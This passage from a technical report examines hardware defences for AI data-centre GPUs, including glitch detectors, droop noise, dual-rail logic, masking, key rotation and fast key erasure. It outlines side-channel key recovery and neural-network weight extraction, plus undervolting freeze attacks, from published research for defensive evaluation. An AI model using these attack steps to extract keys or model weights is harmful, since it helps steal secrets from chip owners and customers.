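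Intel also hired Riscure, a security-testing company, to attack several of the chips with clock, voltage and electromagnetic glitches. Riscure's attacks all failed, and it reported that the countermeasures had detected every successful glitch. This is good evidence, although it comes from Intel's own presentation and the tests did not include lasers.

Askeland and colleagues later found a weakness in the general design. If an attacker adds a second clock tick almost immediately after the first, the launch flip-flop or the comparison gate may not have time to respond. On an FPGA running at slightly reduced voltage, a detector similar to Intel's missed nearly all the faults when the extra tick came at the best moment for the attacker. The researchers reported this to Intel but thought the attack was unlikely to work on its processors, whose gates are much faster. They also say that a phase-locked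 loop, which generates the chip's clock internally from a slower reference, blocks most such attacks.

The circuit guards only the Converged Security and Management Engine, a small processor that serves as the platform's root of trust and sits in a separate chipset from the main processor's cores. When the circuit trips, it resets this engine while the rest of the chip keeps running. Intel warns that even there, a trip point set too aggressively would turn normal voltage droops into false alarms.

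### How noisy a GPU's supply is

Droops in a GPU come in two main forms, which Leng, Zu and Reddi describe in *GPU Voltage Noise*, based on simulations of an older NVIDIA graphics card. Fast droops, at around 100 megahertz, affected small groups of neighbouring cores and came from sudden bursts of activity after a pause. Slower droops, at around 1 megahertz, affected the whole die and came from many cores starting or waiting for data together. The worst droop ranged from 4.6% to 12% of the supply voltage, depending on the program.

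Regular changes in power can make a droop worse. The inductance (*L*) of the package wiring and the capacitance (*C*) of the die form a circuit that oscillates most easily at its resonant frequency, 1/(2π√(*LC*)). If a program's power use rises and falls near that frequency, each swing adds to the last. Jiang and colleagues calculated resonances at 35 and 1.5 megahertz for the A100. In their simulation, a 10-watt swing at 35 megahertz was more harmful than a 100-watt swing at 10 kilohertz.

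Language models produce this kind of pattern because they repeat the same matrix operations in nested loops. In the simulations, most of the resulting power swings were between 10 and 30 megahertz, and the voltage droop exceeded 100 millivolts twice in each inference run. A larger die worsens the problem because its extra capacitance lowers the resonant frequency, making the resonance easier for ordinary software to excite.

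The table compares these droops with the glitches that Ray and colleagues used to test their detector. Each time listed for a simulated droop covers one full oscillation.

| Event | Depth | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Older graphics card, simulated | 4.6–12% at worst, by program | About 10 ns (local) or 1 µs (whole die) |
| Matrix operations in two language models on an A100, simulated | 45–120 mV | 29 ns at the main resonance |
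| A100 running programs designed to cause droop, simulated | 100–250 mV | 29 ns |
| GPU in an industry laboratory, measured | Up to 28% | Nanoseconds |
| Glitches in Ray and colleagues' test | 100–300 mV | 0.4–8 ns |

Attack glitches and the GPU's own voltage droops overlap almost completely in depth. The shortest glitches are faster than the droops, but the package and the die's capacitance would smooth those out.

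Power also changes over longer periods. Uptime Institute's *AI power fluctuations strain both budgets and hardware* (2025) reports that training can push a GPU past its rated power for a few milliseconds at a time. NVIDIA's GB300 systems have added hardware that keeps drawing power when a job pauses, so that demand falls gradually. Voltage regulators can largely correct for changes this slow, but they still alter the die's temperature and therefore the delay sensors' readings.

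### Could a GPU's droop sensors double as attack detectors?

Chip makers already allow for droop by supplying more voltage than the logic usually needs. *Exceeding Conservative Limits* (Papadimitriou, Chatzidimitriou and colleagues, 2020) reports margins of up to 20% on four older NVIDIA GPUs. About 0.1 volts of the margin was for voltage noise, 0.07 for variation between chips and 0.02 for temperature.

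An attack detector's trip point has to fall between the deepest normal droop and the voltage at which the logic fails. If normal droops reach 120 millivolts and the logic fails at a droop of 150, the designer has a 30-millivolt window in which to set the trip point. Manufacturers have a strong reason to narrow this window, since Jiang and colleagues estimate that a 10% margin for droop increases power use by about 20%.

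Adaptive clocking can reduce the margin by slowing the clock during a droop, which gives the gates more time. AMD's Steamroller processor could respond in about three clock cycles, according to Real World Tech's *Adaptive Clocking in AMD’s Steamroller*. *Experimental Verification of Fast Voltage Droop Correction Circuits* (2026) reports test chips that change frequency within one cycle. *Deterministic Frequency and Voltage Enhancements on the POWER10 Processor* (Vanderpool, Restle and colleagues, 2023) describes digital droop sensors that slow down the cores in IBM's POWER10 server processor.

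NVIDIA has studied the technique too. Fojtik, Keller and colleagues built a 16-nanometre research chip with 19 separately clocked regions, and its adaptive clocks improved performance by 10% at the same voltage. In a related study, Kamakshi, Fojtik and colleagues found that fine-grained adaptive clocking could save 78 millivolts of margin. These results do not show which sensors Rubin contains. Intel's detector began as a droop monitor, and a GPU with similar sensors could also use them for security at little extra cost.

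Adaptive clocking can defeat some attacks without identifying them. In *Mitigating Power Supply Glitch based Fault Attacks*, Singh, Kar and colleagues attacked an encryption circuit on a 130-nanometre chip. With an adaptive clock, they could not cause a fault in 10 million encryptions. Under extreme conditions, the clock stopped and the chip produced no output. This approach suits a GPU because slowing down is the right response to both a droop and an attack. However, a three-cycle response at 2 gigahertz takes 1.5 nanoseconds, so a sharp enough local disturbance could cause a fault before the clock responds.

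The droop sensors would need a separate, deeper threshold for security alarms and a route to the security processor that ordinary software cannot switch off. Software should also not be able to read the raw measurements, because they reveal how much power the chip is using and could become a side channel.

A patent shows that NVIDIA is interested in glitch detection as well as droop. Song, Tell and Nedovic (2024), in *Frequency-locked and phase-locked loop-based clock glitch detection for security*, describe a circuit that samples the system clock many times per cycle and reports when the pulse width changes by more than a set limit. *An FLL-Based Clock Glitch Detector for Security Circuits* (Song, Tell and colleagues, 2022), which all three inventors co-wrote, reports that a 5-nanometre prototype can detect changes as small as 3.125% of a 40-megahertz clock cycle, or about 0.8 nanoseconds.

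The patent and prototype do not establish that any NVIDIA GPU contains the detector. The design is also better suited to a slow clock than to the compute cores, because it takes at least 64 samples per cycle, or 128 billion a second at 2 gigahertz. It monitors the clock, so it could miss a voltage glitch that delays the logic but leaves the clock intact.

### The false-alarm calculation

Consider a fleet of 100,000 GPUs, each with 100 sensors that take a billion samples a second. In a year, the fleet takes:

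100,000 × 100 × 10⁹ × (3.2 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 3 × 10²³ samples

For the whole fleet to have only one false alarm a year, each sample's chance of a false alarm must be about 3 in 10²⁴. If the noise in each sample is independent and Gaussian, the threshold has to be about ten standard deviations from the normal reading. If the threshold is 30 millivolts beyond the deepest normal droop, the sensor's random noise can have a standard deviation of at most 3 millivolts.

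Real droops are not independent or Gaussian. They depend on the program, and a training job runs the same program on thousands of GPUs at once. A new program whose timing happens to cause large droops could therefore set off alarms across a fleet within minutes, even if the sensors had raised none for years.

A laboratory could not confirm such a low rate by waiting for alarms. If it ran 1,000 GPUs for a month without a false alarm, it could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about one per GPU every 28 years. That would still allow around 3,600 false alarms a year in a fleet of 100,000. Intel's result of no false alarms is encouraging for its own product but does not show that the rate is this low. A GPU maker would have to measure how close the sensors came to tripping and run programs written to excite the resonances.

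### Filtering, voting and graded responses

As with the laser sensors, the GPU could filter out random noise by waiting for several suspicious readings in a row. The table shows how this would relax the requirement for the same fleet, assuming independent Gaussian noise. The last column gives the shortest glitch that the sensor is sure to catch, if the glitch is deep enough.

| Readings required in a row | Threshold (standard deviations) | Shortest glitch |
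|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 1 ns |
| 2 | 7.0 | 2 ns |
| 3 | 5.5 | 3 ns |
| 4 | 4.7 | 4 ns |
| 10 | 2.6 | 10 ns |

Three readings are enough to nearly halve the threshold, but a 2-gigahertz circuit completes six clock cycles in the time they take, and an attacker may need to corrupt only one. Filtering also does little about droop, because at 35 megahertz the voltage stays below its average for about 14 nanoseconds at a time, long enough to produce ten low readings in a row.

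Voting requires several sensors to agree. If two neighbouring sensors both had to trip, the threshold needed to reject random noise would fall to about seven standard deviations. The detector would still catch a glitch that affects a wide area, but it would miss an electromagnetic pulse that reached only one of the sensors. A natural droop could still easily trip both.

The GPU could also use data about its own workload. Leng and colleagues trained a model to predict local droops from activity in the registers and the units that issue instructions. A security detector could ignore droops that such a model predicted, but an attacker could then time a glitch to coincide with one.

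A graded response makes each false alarm less harmful, so the chip can tolerate more of them. The first alarm might repeat the interrupted security operation, the next might reset the security processor, and only a long series would lock the chip or erase its keys. Resetting is reasonable even if the GPU's own voltage noise caused the alarm, because a droop deep enough to trip a well-calibrated timing detector may also have corrupted the result. However, if the security processor lost its session keys, the reset would interrupt the customer's job.

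The graded approach works because glitch attacks usually take many attempts. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 produces a useful fault and the detector catches 90% of attempts, whether or not they are useful. With no limit on attempts, an attacker would need about 10,000 on average to get a useful fault undetected. If the chip locked after ten alarms, the attacker would get about 11 attempts and have a 0.1% chance of success.

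The chip has to store the alarm count in memory that keeps its contents without power, or an attacker could clear the count by switching the GPU off. False alarms would then accumulate too. If each GPU averaged one false alarm a year, about 8% would reach ten alarms and lock within six years. At one every ten years, about one in a billion would. Letting the count fall over time would reduce these lockouts but would also help a patient attacker.

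A better compromise would be to use a sensitive threshold during start-up and a more tolerant one once the compute cores are busy. The security processor checks the firmware at start-up, before the arithmetic units have any work to do. An attacker who wants to load altered firmware has to interfere during that check, when the die's own noise is low. Keys that the chip uses during a job would still depend on the more tolerant threshold.

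### Ageing, temperature and placement

A glitch detector's threshold may no longer be right a year after the GPU leaves the factory. In *NonSense*, Cetin, Seyed Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) aged an FPGA by running it for 535 hours at 85 °C and 20% above its normal voltage. One ring oscillator slowed by 2.6%, and the reading from one time-to-digital converter fell by 44%, from 58.0 to 32.4 steps. More than three-quarters of each change happened in the first 100 hours.

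A converter's reading depends on when the chip launches and captures the signal as well as on how fast its logic runs, so a small shift in timing can change the count a lot. The chip's logic did not become 44% slower, but a fixed alarm threshold based on that count would no longer be valid.

Even the smaller slowdown, 2.6%, is equivalent to losing about 14 millivolts of supply, according to the delay formula above with a 1-volt supply and V_T at 0.3 volts. That is nearly half of the 30-millivolt window in the earlier example. A replica circuit is partly protected because the logic it imitates ages too. But the two may age at different rates, since a detector switches constantly while a security processor may be idle most of the time. If the detector ages faster, it will raise more false alarms, and if the logic ages faster, the detector may miss attacks.

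A sensor can also stop working without raising an alarm. In the same experiment, the FPGA's built-in temperature sensor gave invalid readings from the 36-hour check onwards, and Cetin and colleagues observed no alarm. They recommend checking the sensors' health separately and doing limited recalibration in trusted conditions.

Temperature also affects the sensors. Cetin and colleagues placed 79 time-to-digital converters across a second FPGA and varied the temperature from 0 to 80 °C. Some converters sped up as the chip warmed and others slowed down, so one correction for the whole chip would not have worked. A GPU would need a correction for each sensor that stayed accurate as hot spots moved around the die. The ageing test was much harsher than normal use, and FPGA wiring differs from a GPU's, so these effects could be much larger or smaller on Rubin.

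A sensor next to the security processor could still miss an attack there. *GlitchSnipe* (Khojasteh Dana, Khalaj Monfared and colleagues, 2026) showed that different frequencies spread through a chip's power delivery network in different patterns. The researchers caused faults in particular regions of several FPGAs by adding a steady oscillation at one chosen frequency to the supply voltage. Moving a circuit slightly could make it much more or less vulnerable.

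An attacker could look for a frequency that disturbs the security processor but has little effect on its sensors. With a hundred sensors on a Rubin package, each would cover about 16 mm², which is larger than a whole smartcard chip. Adding more would close some gaps but cause more false alarms, and a sensor may still fire too late for the chip to erase its keys. The best place for a detector is inside the security processor, among the slowest paths it is meant to protect. The manufacturer would have to test the finished GPU at every frequency that can reach the die, and repeat the test whenever a new layout moved the processor or its sensors.

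## Could dual-rail logic hide what a GPU computes?

Dual-rail logic makes a circuit draw nearly the same current whatever data it is processing, so an attacker who measures the current learns little. The extra area and delay are acceptable in a small encryption engine. Judging by the overheads measured on a real chip, a two-die GPU built entirely in dual-rail logic would need six dies and run at about a quarter of its original clock speed.

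### Why ordinary logic leaks

Almost all digital chips use CMOS, a circuit style in which a gate draws current from the power supply mainly when its output rises from 0 to 1. Raising a wire of capacitance *C* to a voltage *V* takes *CV*² of energy from the supply. When the output falls, the charge drains to ground, and when the output stays the same, the gate draws almost nothing. The supply current therefore depends on the data, as Hwang, Tiri and colleagues explain in *AES-Based Security Coprocessor IC in 0.18-μm CMOS* (2006).

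An attacker can use this to find a key. With AES, a cipher in wide use for bulk data, the attack works as follows:

1. Record the supply current during thousands of encryptions whose outputs the attacker knows.
2. Guess one byte of the key, which has 256 possible values.
3. For each guess, calculate how many bits of a particular register would have changed in each encryption.
4. Keep the guess whose predictions correlate best with the recorded currents.

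The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 for each of the key's 16 bytes, using the same recordings. That takes 4,096 guesses, instead of the 2¹²⁸ needed to try every possible key. The number of recordings needed is roughly proportional to 1/ρ², where ρ is the correlation for the correct guess, so doubling the noise means the attacker needs roughly four times as many recordings.

### An AND gate on two rails

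Dual-rail precharge logic carries each bit on two wires. A high voltage on the "true" wire means 1, and a high voltage on the "false" wire means 0. Hwang and colleagues used a version called wave dynamic differential logic (WDDL), which designers can build from ordinary gates. To compute A AND B, WDDL feeds the two true wires into an AND gate and the two false wires into an OR gate.

Each clock cycle has two phases. During precharge, all four input wires are at 0, so both outputs are at 0 too. During evaluation, one wire of each input pair rises, with these results:

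| A | B | True output (AND gate) | False output (OR gate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Stays at 0 | Rises to 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Stays at 0 | Rises to 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Stays at 0 | Rises to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Rises to 1 | Stays at 0 |

Exactly one output rises in every case and falls again in the next precharge. An ordinary AND gate draws current only when its output changes from 0 to 1.

The current is constant only if the two output wires have the same capacitance. If the false wire is longer, a 0 uses more energy than a 1. Hwang and colleagues therefore ran each pair of wires side by side, in the same layers and at the same length. For some key bytes, the finished chip drew less current when more bits changed, which shows that some imbalance remained. The AND and OR gates also differ in their transistors.

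Timing can leak data even when the capacitances match. Suppose A's wires change slightly before B's. If A is 0, its false wire rises and the OR gate's output rises immediately. If A is 1, neither output can rise until B arrives. The same total charge flows in both cases, but its timing reveals A. Engineers call this early evaluation.

Nawaz, Kamel and colleagues compared ordinary and dual-rail versions of an AES component at 65 and 28 nanometres. They note that dual-rail styles weaken the signal but don't fully prevent attacks, which they attribute mainly to practical difficulties such as balancing the wires.

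### What dual-rail logic cost on a real chip

The WDDL chip held two versions of the same security coprocessor, one ordinary and one dual-rail, on a 180-nanometre process. Tiri, Hwang and colleagues, in *Prototype IC with WDDL and Differential Routing*, and Hwang and colleagues report these results:

| | Ordinary | Dual-rail | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the AES engine | 0.79 mm² | 2.45 mm² | 3.1 |
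| Power of the AES engine at 50 MHz | 54 mW | 200 mW (estimated) | 3.7 |
| Power of the whole coprocessor at 50 MHz | 36 mW | 486 mW | 13.5 |
| Maximum clock of the AES engine | 330 MHz | 85.5 MHz | 0.26 |
| Average measurements to find a key byte | About 2,100 | About 255,000, for the bytes found | 120 |

Precharge takes up more than half of each cycle at the top speed, which accounts for much of the slowdown. The ordinary coprocessor used less power than its AES engine did alone because the engine was idle for part of the test, while the dual-rail version kept switching every wire even when idle.

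Tiri and colleagues recovered 11 of the dual-rail engine's 16 key bytes within 1.5 million measurements, which their equipment could take in about an hour. The other five bytes have 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, which a computer testing a billion keys a second could try in 18 minutes. They call the attack practically infeasible, which overstates the protection. However, they used a signal marking the start of each encryption, which a real attacker might not have.

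Later designs tend to use dual-rail logic for only part of a cipher. Kaps and Velegalati's *DPA Resistant AES on FPGA using Partial DDL* proposes this for FPGAs, where full protection can multiply the area by up to 11. *A 4900-μm2 839-Mb/s Side-Channel Attack-Resistant AES-128 in 14-nm CMOS* (Kaul, Anders and colleagues, 2020) describes an AES engine that uses dual-rail circuits only for the step that adds the key and takes up 0.0049 mm² in total.

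### A whole GPU in dual-rail logic

Consider a GPU package with two 800 mm² dies that draws 1 kilowatt at 2 gigahertz, similar to a Blackwell package at its lowest power setting. Applying the WDDL chip's ratios to all of it gives:

| | Ordinary GPU | Dual-rail GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 1,600 mm², two dies | About 5,000 mm², just over six dies |
| Clock | 2 GHz | 0.52 GHz |
| Power at that clock | 1 kW | 1–3.5 kW |
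| Dies needed to match the original speed | 2 | About 24 |
| Power needed to match the original speed | 1 kW | 3.7–13.5 kW |

The lower power figures use the ratio for the busy AES engine, and the higher ones use the ratio for the whole coprocessor.

The estimate is rough. Hwang and colleagues say purpose-designed gates would be smaller and use less power than the standard gates WDDL uses. Caches also take up a large part of a GPU die. If half the die area needed no change, the GPU would need about four dies instead of six. Even so, a GPU maker could not sell a product with twice the silicon and a quarter of the speed.

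Dual-rail logic would increase power use especially sharply in arrays of multipliers. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier starts with 64 AND gates, one for each pair of input bits. With random inputs, each gate outputs a 1 a quarter of the time, so its output rises from 0 to 1 in an average of 3 out of 16 cycles, or 12 rises per cycle across the 64 gates. In dual-rail logic, one wire of every pair rises every cycle, so there are 64 rises, more than five times as many.

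Real AI workloads widen the gap because many of the numbers are zero. If half the values on one input are zero, only about seven of the ordinary gates' outputs rise per cycle, but the dual-rail version still has 64 rises. The dual-rail multiplier also keeps switching while the GPU waits for data from memory. The designer could stop the clock in idle blocks, but an attacker could then see when each block was working. The extra switching is partly offset because dual-rail wires rise only once per cycle, whereas wires in an ordinary multiplier often flip several times before settling.

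A dual-rail GPU would also have less of the voltage droop that makes glitch detectors unreliable, because its power use would hardly change between busy and idle periods.

### Weights recovered from small GPUs

The attack on AES also works on a neural network. The attacker sends the network known inputs, guesses a weight, predicts the resulting intermediate sums and checks whether they correlate with the measurements. The attacker can measure the electromagnetic field near the chip instead of the supply current.

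In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues extracted neural-network parameters from two small NVIDIA boards made for devices such as cameras and drones. They removed the heat sinks, cooled the chips with a fan and held a probe between capacitors near the chip. They extracted 9,564 parameters in two layers of an image-recognition network from a Jetson Nano, using up to 20 million measurements that took ten days to collect. They also extracted 316 parameters in one layer from a newer Jetson Orin Nano, using up to 3 million measurements, though 300,000 were enough on average. The team told NVIDIA, which acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access.

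That attack targeted the GPU's general-purpose cores. Large models mostly run on tensor cores, which are dedicated matrix-multiplication units. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) showed that these leak too. The researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network on the Orin Nano, choosing the inputs so that each sum depended on only one unknown weight. The paper gives averages of both 100,000 and 300,000 measurements per weight. In the best case, combining three related signals reduced this to about 10,000.

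*Kraken* also describes a test with an antenna one metre from an RTX 4090, a large consumer GPU, with glass in between. The attack assumed knowledge of seven weights and searched for the eighth among 5,106 candidates. After 2 million measurements, the correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. The paper calls this a proof of concept with limited practical use. A metal enclosure would block the signal at that distance.

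Other experiments extracted less detailed information from data-centre GPUs. *Energon* (2025) used power readings from an NVIDIA A40 to distinguish between transformer models of different sizes. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) found that an ordinary user's program could read an A100's total power every 20 milliseconds while another user's model ran on it. The GPU completes tens of millions of clock cycles in that time, so such readings cannot isolate one multiplication.

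An attacker might also want a user's text. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, held a probe under a Raspberry Pi 5 running a small language model. They identified with 97.2% accuracy which of 50 sensitive words the model had generated. The model ran on a CPU at a fixed 1.5 gigahertz, which is a much easier target than a GPU.

The probe could be inside the package. In *Spying Across Chiplets*, Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues (2026) simulated a malicious chiplet that picks up signals from its neighbour's power line, and recovered an 8-bit key from 256 measurements. But the victim was a tiny circuit designed for a 130-nanometre process, and the simulation left out the capacitors that normally smooth a chip's power supply. The spying chiplet needs an antenna or similar structure and a way to digitise what it receives, so an attacker would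 have to tamper with the GPU's supply chain to install one.

### How far this carries over to data-centre GPUs

Parallel work makes the measurements noisier. If *N* similar units work on unrelated data and a probe picks up all of them equally, the correlation with any one unit falls as 1/√*N*, so the attacker needs *N* times as many measurements. The Orin Nano has eight streaming multiprocessors (NVIDIA's processing blocks), and the H100 has 132. By this rule, 300,000 measurements on the Orin Nano would become about 5 million on the H100, which is still feasible. Almusaddar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *ShadowScope* that operations shift in time as the GPU schedules its work, which makes the recordings hard to align.

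An attacker can avoid some of this noise by holding a small probe directly over one multiprocessor. *BarraCUDA* suggests using several probes at once on a large GPU. To get close enough, the attacker would have to take off the lid and cold plate, and would then need another way to remove a kilowatt of heat while the model ran. A fan was enough to cool a Jetson board that uses around ten watts.

The number of weights is a bigger obstacle. *BarraCUDA* took about five minutes to calculate each 8-bit weight once the measurements were ready. At that rate, a model with 3.6 terabytes of 8-bit weights, as in the earlier 72-GPU example, would take 34 million years, or 340 years on 100,000 computers. Deeper layers are harder because each sum can depend on four unknown weights, so the attacker has to test about 4 billion combinations. According to *Kraken*, choosing inputs that avoid this problem does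 not work on language models.

However, a thief may need only part of the model. Many companies adapt an open model by training a small set of extra weights, a method called LoRA. If there were 10 million of these weights and recovering each one took five minutes, 1,000 computers could recover them all in 35 days. Faster software could shorten this considerably.

Keys are a more realistic target because they are short. *Side Channel Analysis and Resiliency Targeting Accelerators*, a project summary, describes power, timing and radiation attacks on encryption programs running on GPUs. None of the experiments described here extracted a key from the dedicated security processor of a data-centre GPU. But that processor is a small circuit that repeats the same operations, so it resembles the WDDL chip's AES engine more than it resembles the tensor cores.

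### Masking

Masking splits each secret value into random shares. To hide a bit *x*, the circuit generates a random bit *r* and computes on *r* and *x* XOR *r*. Each share is random on its own, so a measurement that depends on only one of them reveals nothing about *x*. The attacker has to combine measurements of both shares. Noise makes this much harder, so masking should work well on a noisy GPU.

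The hard part is computing with the shares without recombining them. XOR is easy, because the circuit can process each share separately. Multiplication needs extra terms that mix the shares, and fresh random bits to keep them independent. In ordinary CMOS, brief flips on the wires can also undo the protection if they depend on both shares.

In *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021) masked a neural-network circuit, which multiplied the product of its area and delay by 4.7 to 5.4. The masked circuit resisted the basic form of the attack for millions of measurements. *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures* describes a fabricated 28-nanometre chip that uses a form of masking designed to tolerate brief flips. The chip takes 64% more area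 than an unprotected design, uses 5.5 times the energy and runs at 125 megahertz. On the example GPU, those ratios would mean more than three dies and 5.5 kilowatts for the same work. Masking would therefore need less silicon than dual-rail logic, but it would still use far too much power to protect the weights.

For a cipher, the overhead is easier to accept. According to *A 7-Gbps SCA-Resistant Multiplicative-Masked AES Engine in Intel 4 CMOS*, conventional masking more than doubles the area of the substitution tables in AES. Intel's engine uses a form of masking that takes less area, multiplying each value by a random number. Zero times any number is zero, so this leaves zero-valued bytes exposed, and the engine uses a few dual-rail circuits to protect them.

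### Voltage regulation and added noise

An on-chip voltage regulator can hide a circuit's current from anyone measuring the supply pins. According to Ghosh, Seo and colleagues, earlier circuits that smoothed or randomised the current resisted attacks that used around 10 million measurements. A later method, which strongly suppresses variations in current before they reach the supply, resisted attacks that used more than a billion.

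These results are for encryption circuits. A linear regulator would waste too much power on a whole GPU, because lowering the voltage by 0.1 volts at 1,000 amperes would turn 100 watts into heat on each die. The same voltage drop would waste 10 milliwatts for a key-handling circuit that draws 0.1 amperes. The regulator hides only the current that passes through it, so an attacker with a probe directly over the circuit might still pick up the original signal.

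Adding noise is simpler but less effective. A noise generator that doubled the total noise would only quadruple the number of measurements an attacker needs, and it would add to the chip's power use. In the GPU project mentioned above, rewriting programs to obscure their power use only doubled that number. The compute cores already produce plenty of noise, but an attacker could keep them idle while the security processor used a key.

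### Changing keys often

An attacker who needs thousands of measurements of the same key will fail if the chip replaces the key before the attacker has collected them. A GPU has to replace its keys very often because it can encrypt so much data so quickly. An H100's PCIe link can carry about 64 gigabytes a second in each direction, or 4 billion 16-byte AES blocks. At that rate, the GPU would encrypt 1.5 million blocks, the number Tiri and colleagues measured, in less than half a millisecond.

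If the CPU and GPU derived a new key every 1,000 blocks, using two extra encryptions each time, the overhead would be only 0.2%. Changing keys this often would not be enough to protect an ordinary engine, since attackers recovered one key byte from the unprotected counterpart of the WDDL engine after 320 measurements. The easiest byte on the dual-rail WDDL version took about 21,000, so light protection and frequent key changes would work well together. The parent keys need the same treatment, because an attacker could otherwise target them.

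The device identity key cannot change, because it is stored in fuses. The GPU could be designed to use the key only at start-up, but an attacker can restart the GPU repeatedly. At ten seconds per restart, 255,000 measurements would take about a month. Frequent changes cannot protect the weights either, because the GPU has to use the same weights for every request.

### Dual-rail logic for the keys alone

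Tiri and colleagues recommend putting everything that handles secrets in one small part of the chip and protecting only that part. Their dual-rail AES engine would add 1.7 mm² to a GPU, or 0.2% of one die, even at its original size in a 180-nanometre process.

Speed matters more than area for the engines that encrypt traffic. Kaul and colleagues' engine runs at 839 megabits a second, so keeping up with the PCIe link in one direction would take about 610 copies, which would occupy 3 mm². The newer Intel engine runs at 7 gigabits a second, so 73 copies would be enough. A GPU maker would therefore have room to protect both the identity keys and the session keys, although NVLink carries far more data than PCIe and would need many more engines.

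Dual-rail logic hides switching from power measurements, but its registers still hold the key when switching stops. An attacker could therefore halt the chip and read the key with a laser. To prevent this, the key-handling circuits would also need to detect a stopped clock and clear their registers without relying on that clock.

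## Could keys and weights be erased before an attacker reads them?

A GPU could clear a 256-bit key in about a nanosecond, but overwriting its main memory would take tens of milliseconds. An attacker may be able to collapse the supply voltage in less than a microsecond, so fast erasure is realistic for keys but can protect the weights only if the GPU encrypts its memory under one of those keys. The key is safe only if the erasing circuit still works when the rest of the chip has stopped, and it did not on several commercial chips that researchers tested in 2025 and 2026.

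### From the sensor to the erased key

Erasure takes four steps. A sensor responds to a disturbance, a circuit decides whether to treat it as an attack, a signal carries the alarm across the die, and the register clears. The key is safe if:

t_sense + t_decide + t_carry + t_erase < t_available

Here t_available is the time from the start of the disturbance until the chip can no longer act or the attacker has the key. Cetin and colleagues argue that designers should use the worst case for the whole path, because a fast sensor doesn't help if a later step is slow.

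Suppose that at normal voltage the sensor takes 1 nanosecond, the decision 10, the signal's trip across the die 4 and the clearing 1, for a total of 16. Gates slow down as the supply voltage falls. By the delay formula used earlier for glitches, with transistors that switch on at 0.3 volts, gates are about six times slower at 0.5 volts than at 1 volt, and about 20 times slower at 0.4 volts. If every step slowed equally, the 16 nanoseconds would become about 100 at 0.5 volts and more than 300 at 0.4 volts. The formula is only rough at such low voltages, but the alarm clearly travels slowest when the chip has the least time left. Ageing and temperature can slow it further, and the attacker can choose when to attack.

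### How much there is to erase

The table uses the H100, which has 50 megabytes in its largest cache and 80 gigabytes of main memory. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report on hardware for verifying how AI chips are used, puts the H100's memory bandwidth at about 3 terabytes a second. The cache figures assume either 5 terabytes a second through the normal write path or special circuits that clear one row of every memory array per clock cycle. For the special circuits, they assume 512 rows per array and a 2-gigahertz clock.

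| Secret | Size | Time to erase |
|---|---|---|
| Key in a register | 32 bytes | About 1 ns, if all the bits clear together |
| Weights and data in the largest cache | 50 MB | 10 µs by normal writing, or 0.26 µs row by row |
| Weights in high-bandwidth memory | 80 GB | 27 ms |
| Identity key in fuses | A few dozen bytes | Cannot be cleared, only overwritten by blowing more fuses |

Cutting the power does not erase memory instantly either. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026) describes how researchers recovered secrets from ordinary memory chips shortly after power loss, and how others preserved on-chip SRAM across a restart by holding a steady voltage on a power pin. High-bandwidth memory is harder to move to another machine because it is bonded into the package, but an attacker could still try to restart the GPU with other firmware before the contents faded. The root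 of trust could block this attack by overwriting the memory at every start, before it lets any other code run. The 27-millisecond delay would not matter at start-up.

If the GPU encrypted everything it sent to the memory stacks, destroying one 32-byte key would make all 80 gigabytes unreadable at once. The H100 has no such encryption, and adding it would take a lot of hardware. An AES engine that handled one 16-byte block per cycle at 2 gigahertz would process 32 gigabytes a second, so the GPU would need about 94 of them to keep up with its memory.

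The caches and registers would still hold unencrypted data, because the arithmetic units cannot compute on encrypted weights. An attacker who froze the chip could try to read this data. It would include very little of the model, but a cache could contain a customer's complete confidential document.

### Chips that froze before they could erase

Mitard and colleagues presented the undervolting attack mentioned earlier, Chypnosis, at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. It lowers the voltage far enough that logic stops working, but not so far that memory loses its contents. In this range, the clocks stop but the registers keep their data. One chip kept its data at voltages as low as 0.2 volts.

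The researchers tested AMD and Microchip FPGAs made on 28-nanometre processes. When the voltage fell quickly, the protections failed at different steps:

| Protection | Result |
|---|---|
| Two clock monitors built from the FPGA's own logic | Both raised the alarm, but the registers never loaded the random values meant to replace the secret |
| AMD's built-in voltage monitor | No alarm, because the fall was over before the monitor could report it |
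| Microchip's built-in anti-tamper module | No alarm and no erasure, although a slower fall set off both low-voltage alarms |
| Alert handler of OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust | Bypassed on an FPGA; its response takes at least four clock cycles, or 167 ns |

The clock monitors show a designer most clearly why testing only for an alarm is not enough. Both worked as sensors, but the erasure failed because the registers needed one more clock tick to load the random values, and that tick never reached them.

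Imaging a single flip-flop on the frozen chip with a laser took about 35 minutes, far too long on a running chip. Mitard and colleagues also recovered part of a masked AES key without a laser, by measuring the impedance of the frozen chip's power delivery network. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* points out that well-designed systems keep keys in registers only briefly, but freezing the chip defeats this precaution by giving the attacker unlimited time.

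AMD considers two of its FPGA families affected and is still investigating a dozen other product lines. It says the attack can apply to any chip without an effective response to undervoltage. That would include GPUs, although nobody has published a test on one. Mitard and colleagues note that the built-in sensors they bypassed are fixed circuits like those in any other chip, but that FPGAs have more internal capacitance than ordinary chips, which may make FPGAs easier to freeze.

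### Clearing a register without a clock

An asynchronous reset clears a flip-flop's stored bit immediately, without waiting for a clock tick. Mitard and colleagues connected a clock-stop sensor directly to such resets. The sensor sends the clock signal down a chain of gates and samples it at several points. While the clock is running, some points are high and others are low. If they all match, the clock has stopped and the sensor clears the registers. This design protected every system they evaluated, even as the voltage collapsed.

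AMD now recommends a clock monitor with an asynchronous reset, and so does Microchip's *PSIRT-118* (2025). AMD says it believes this can work but has not confirmed it.

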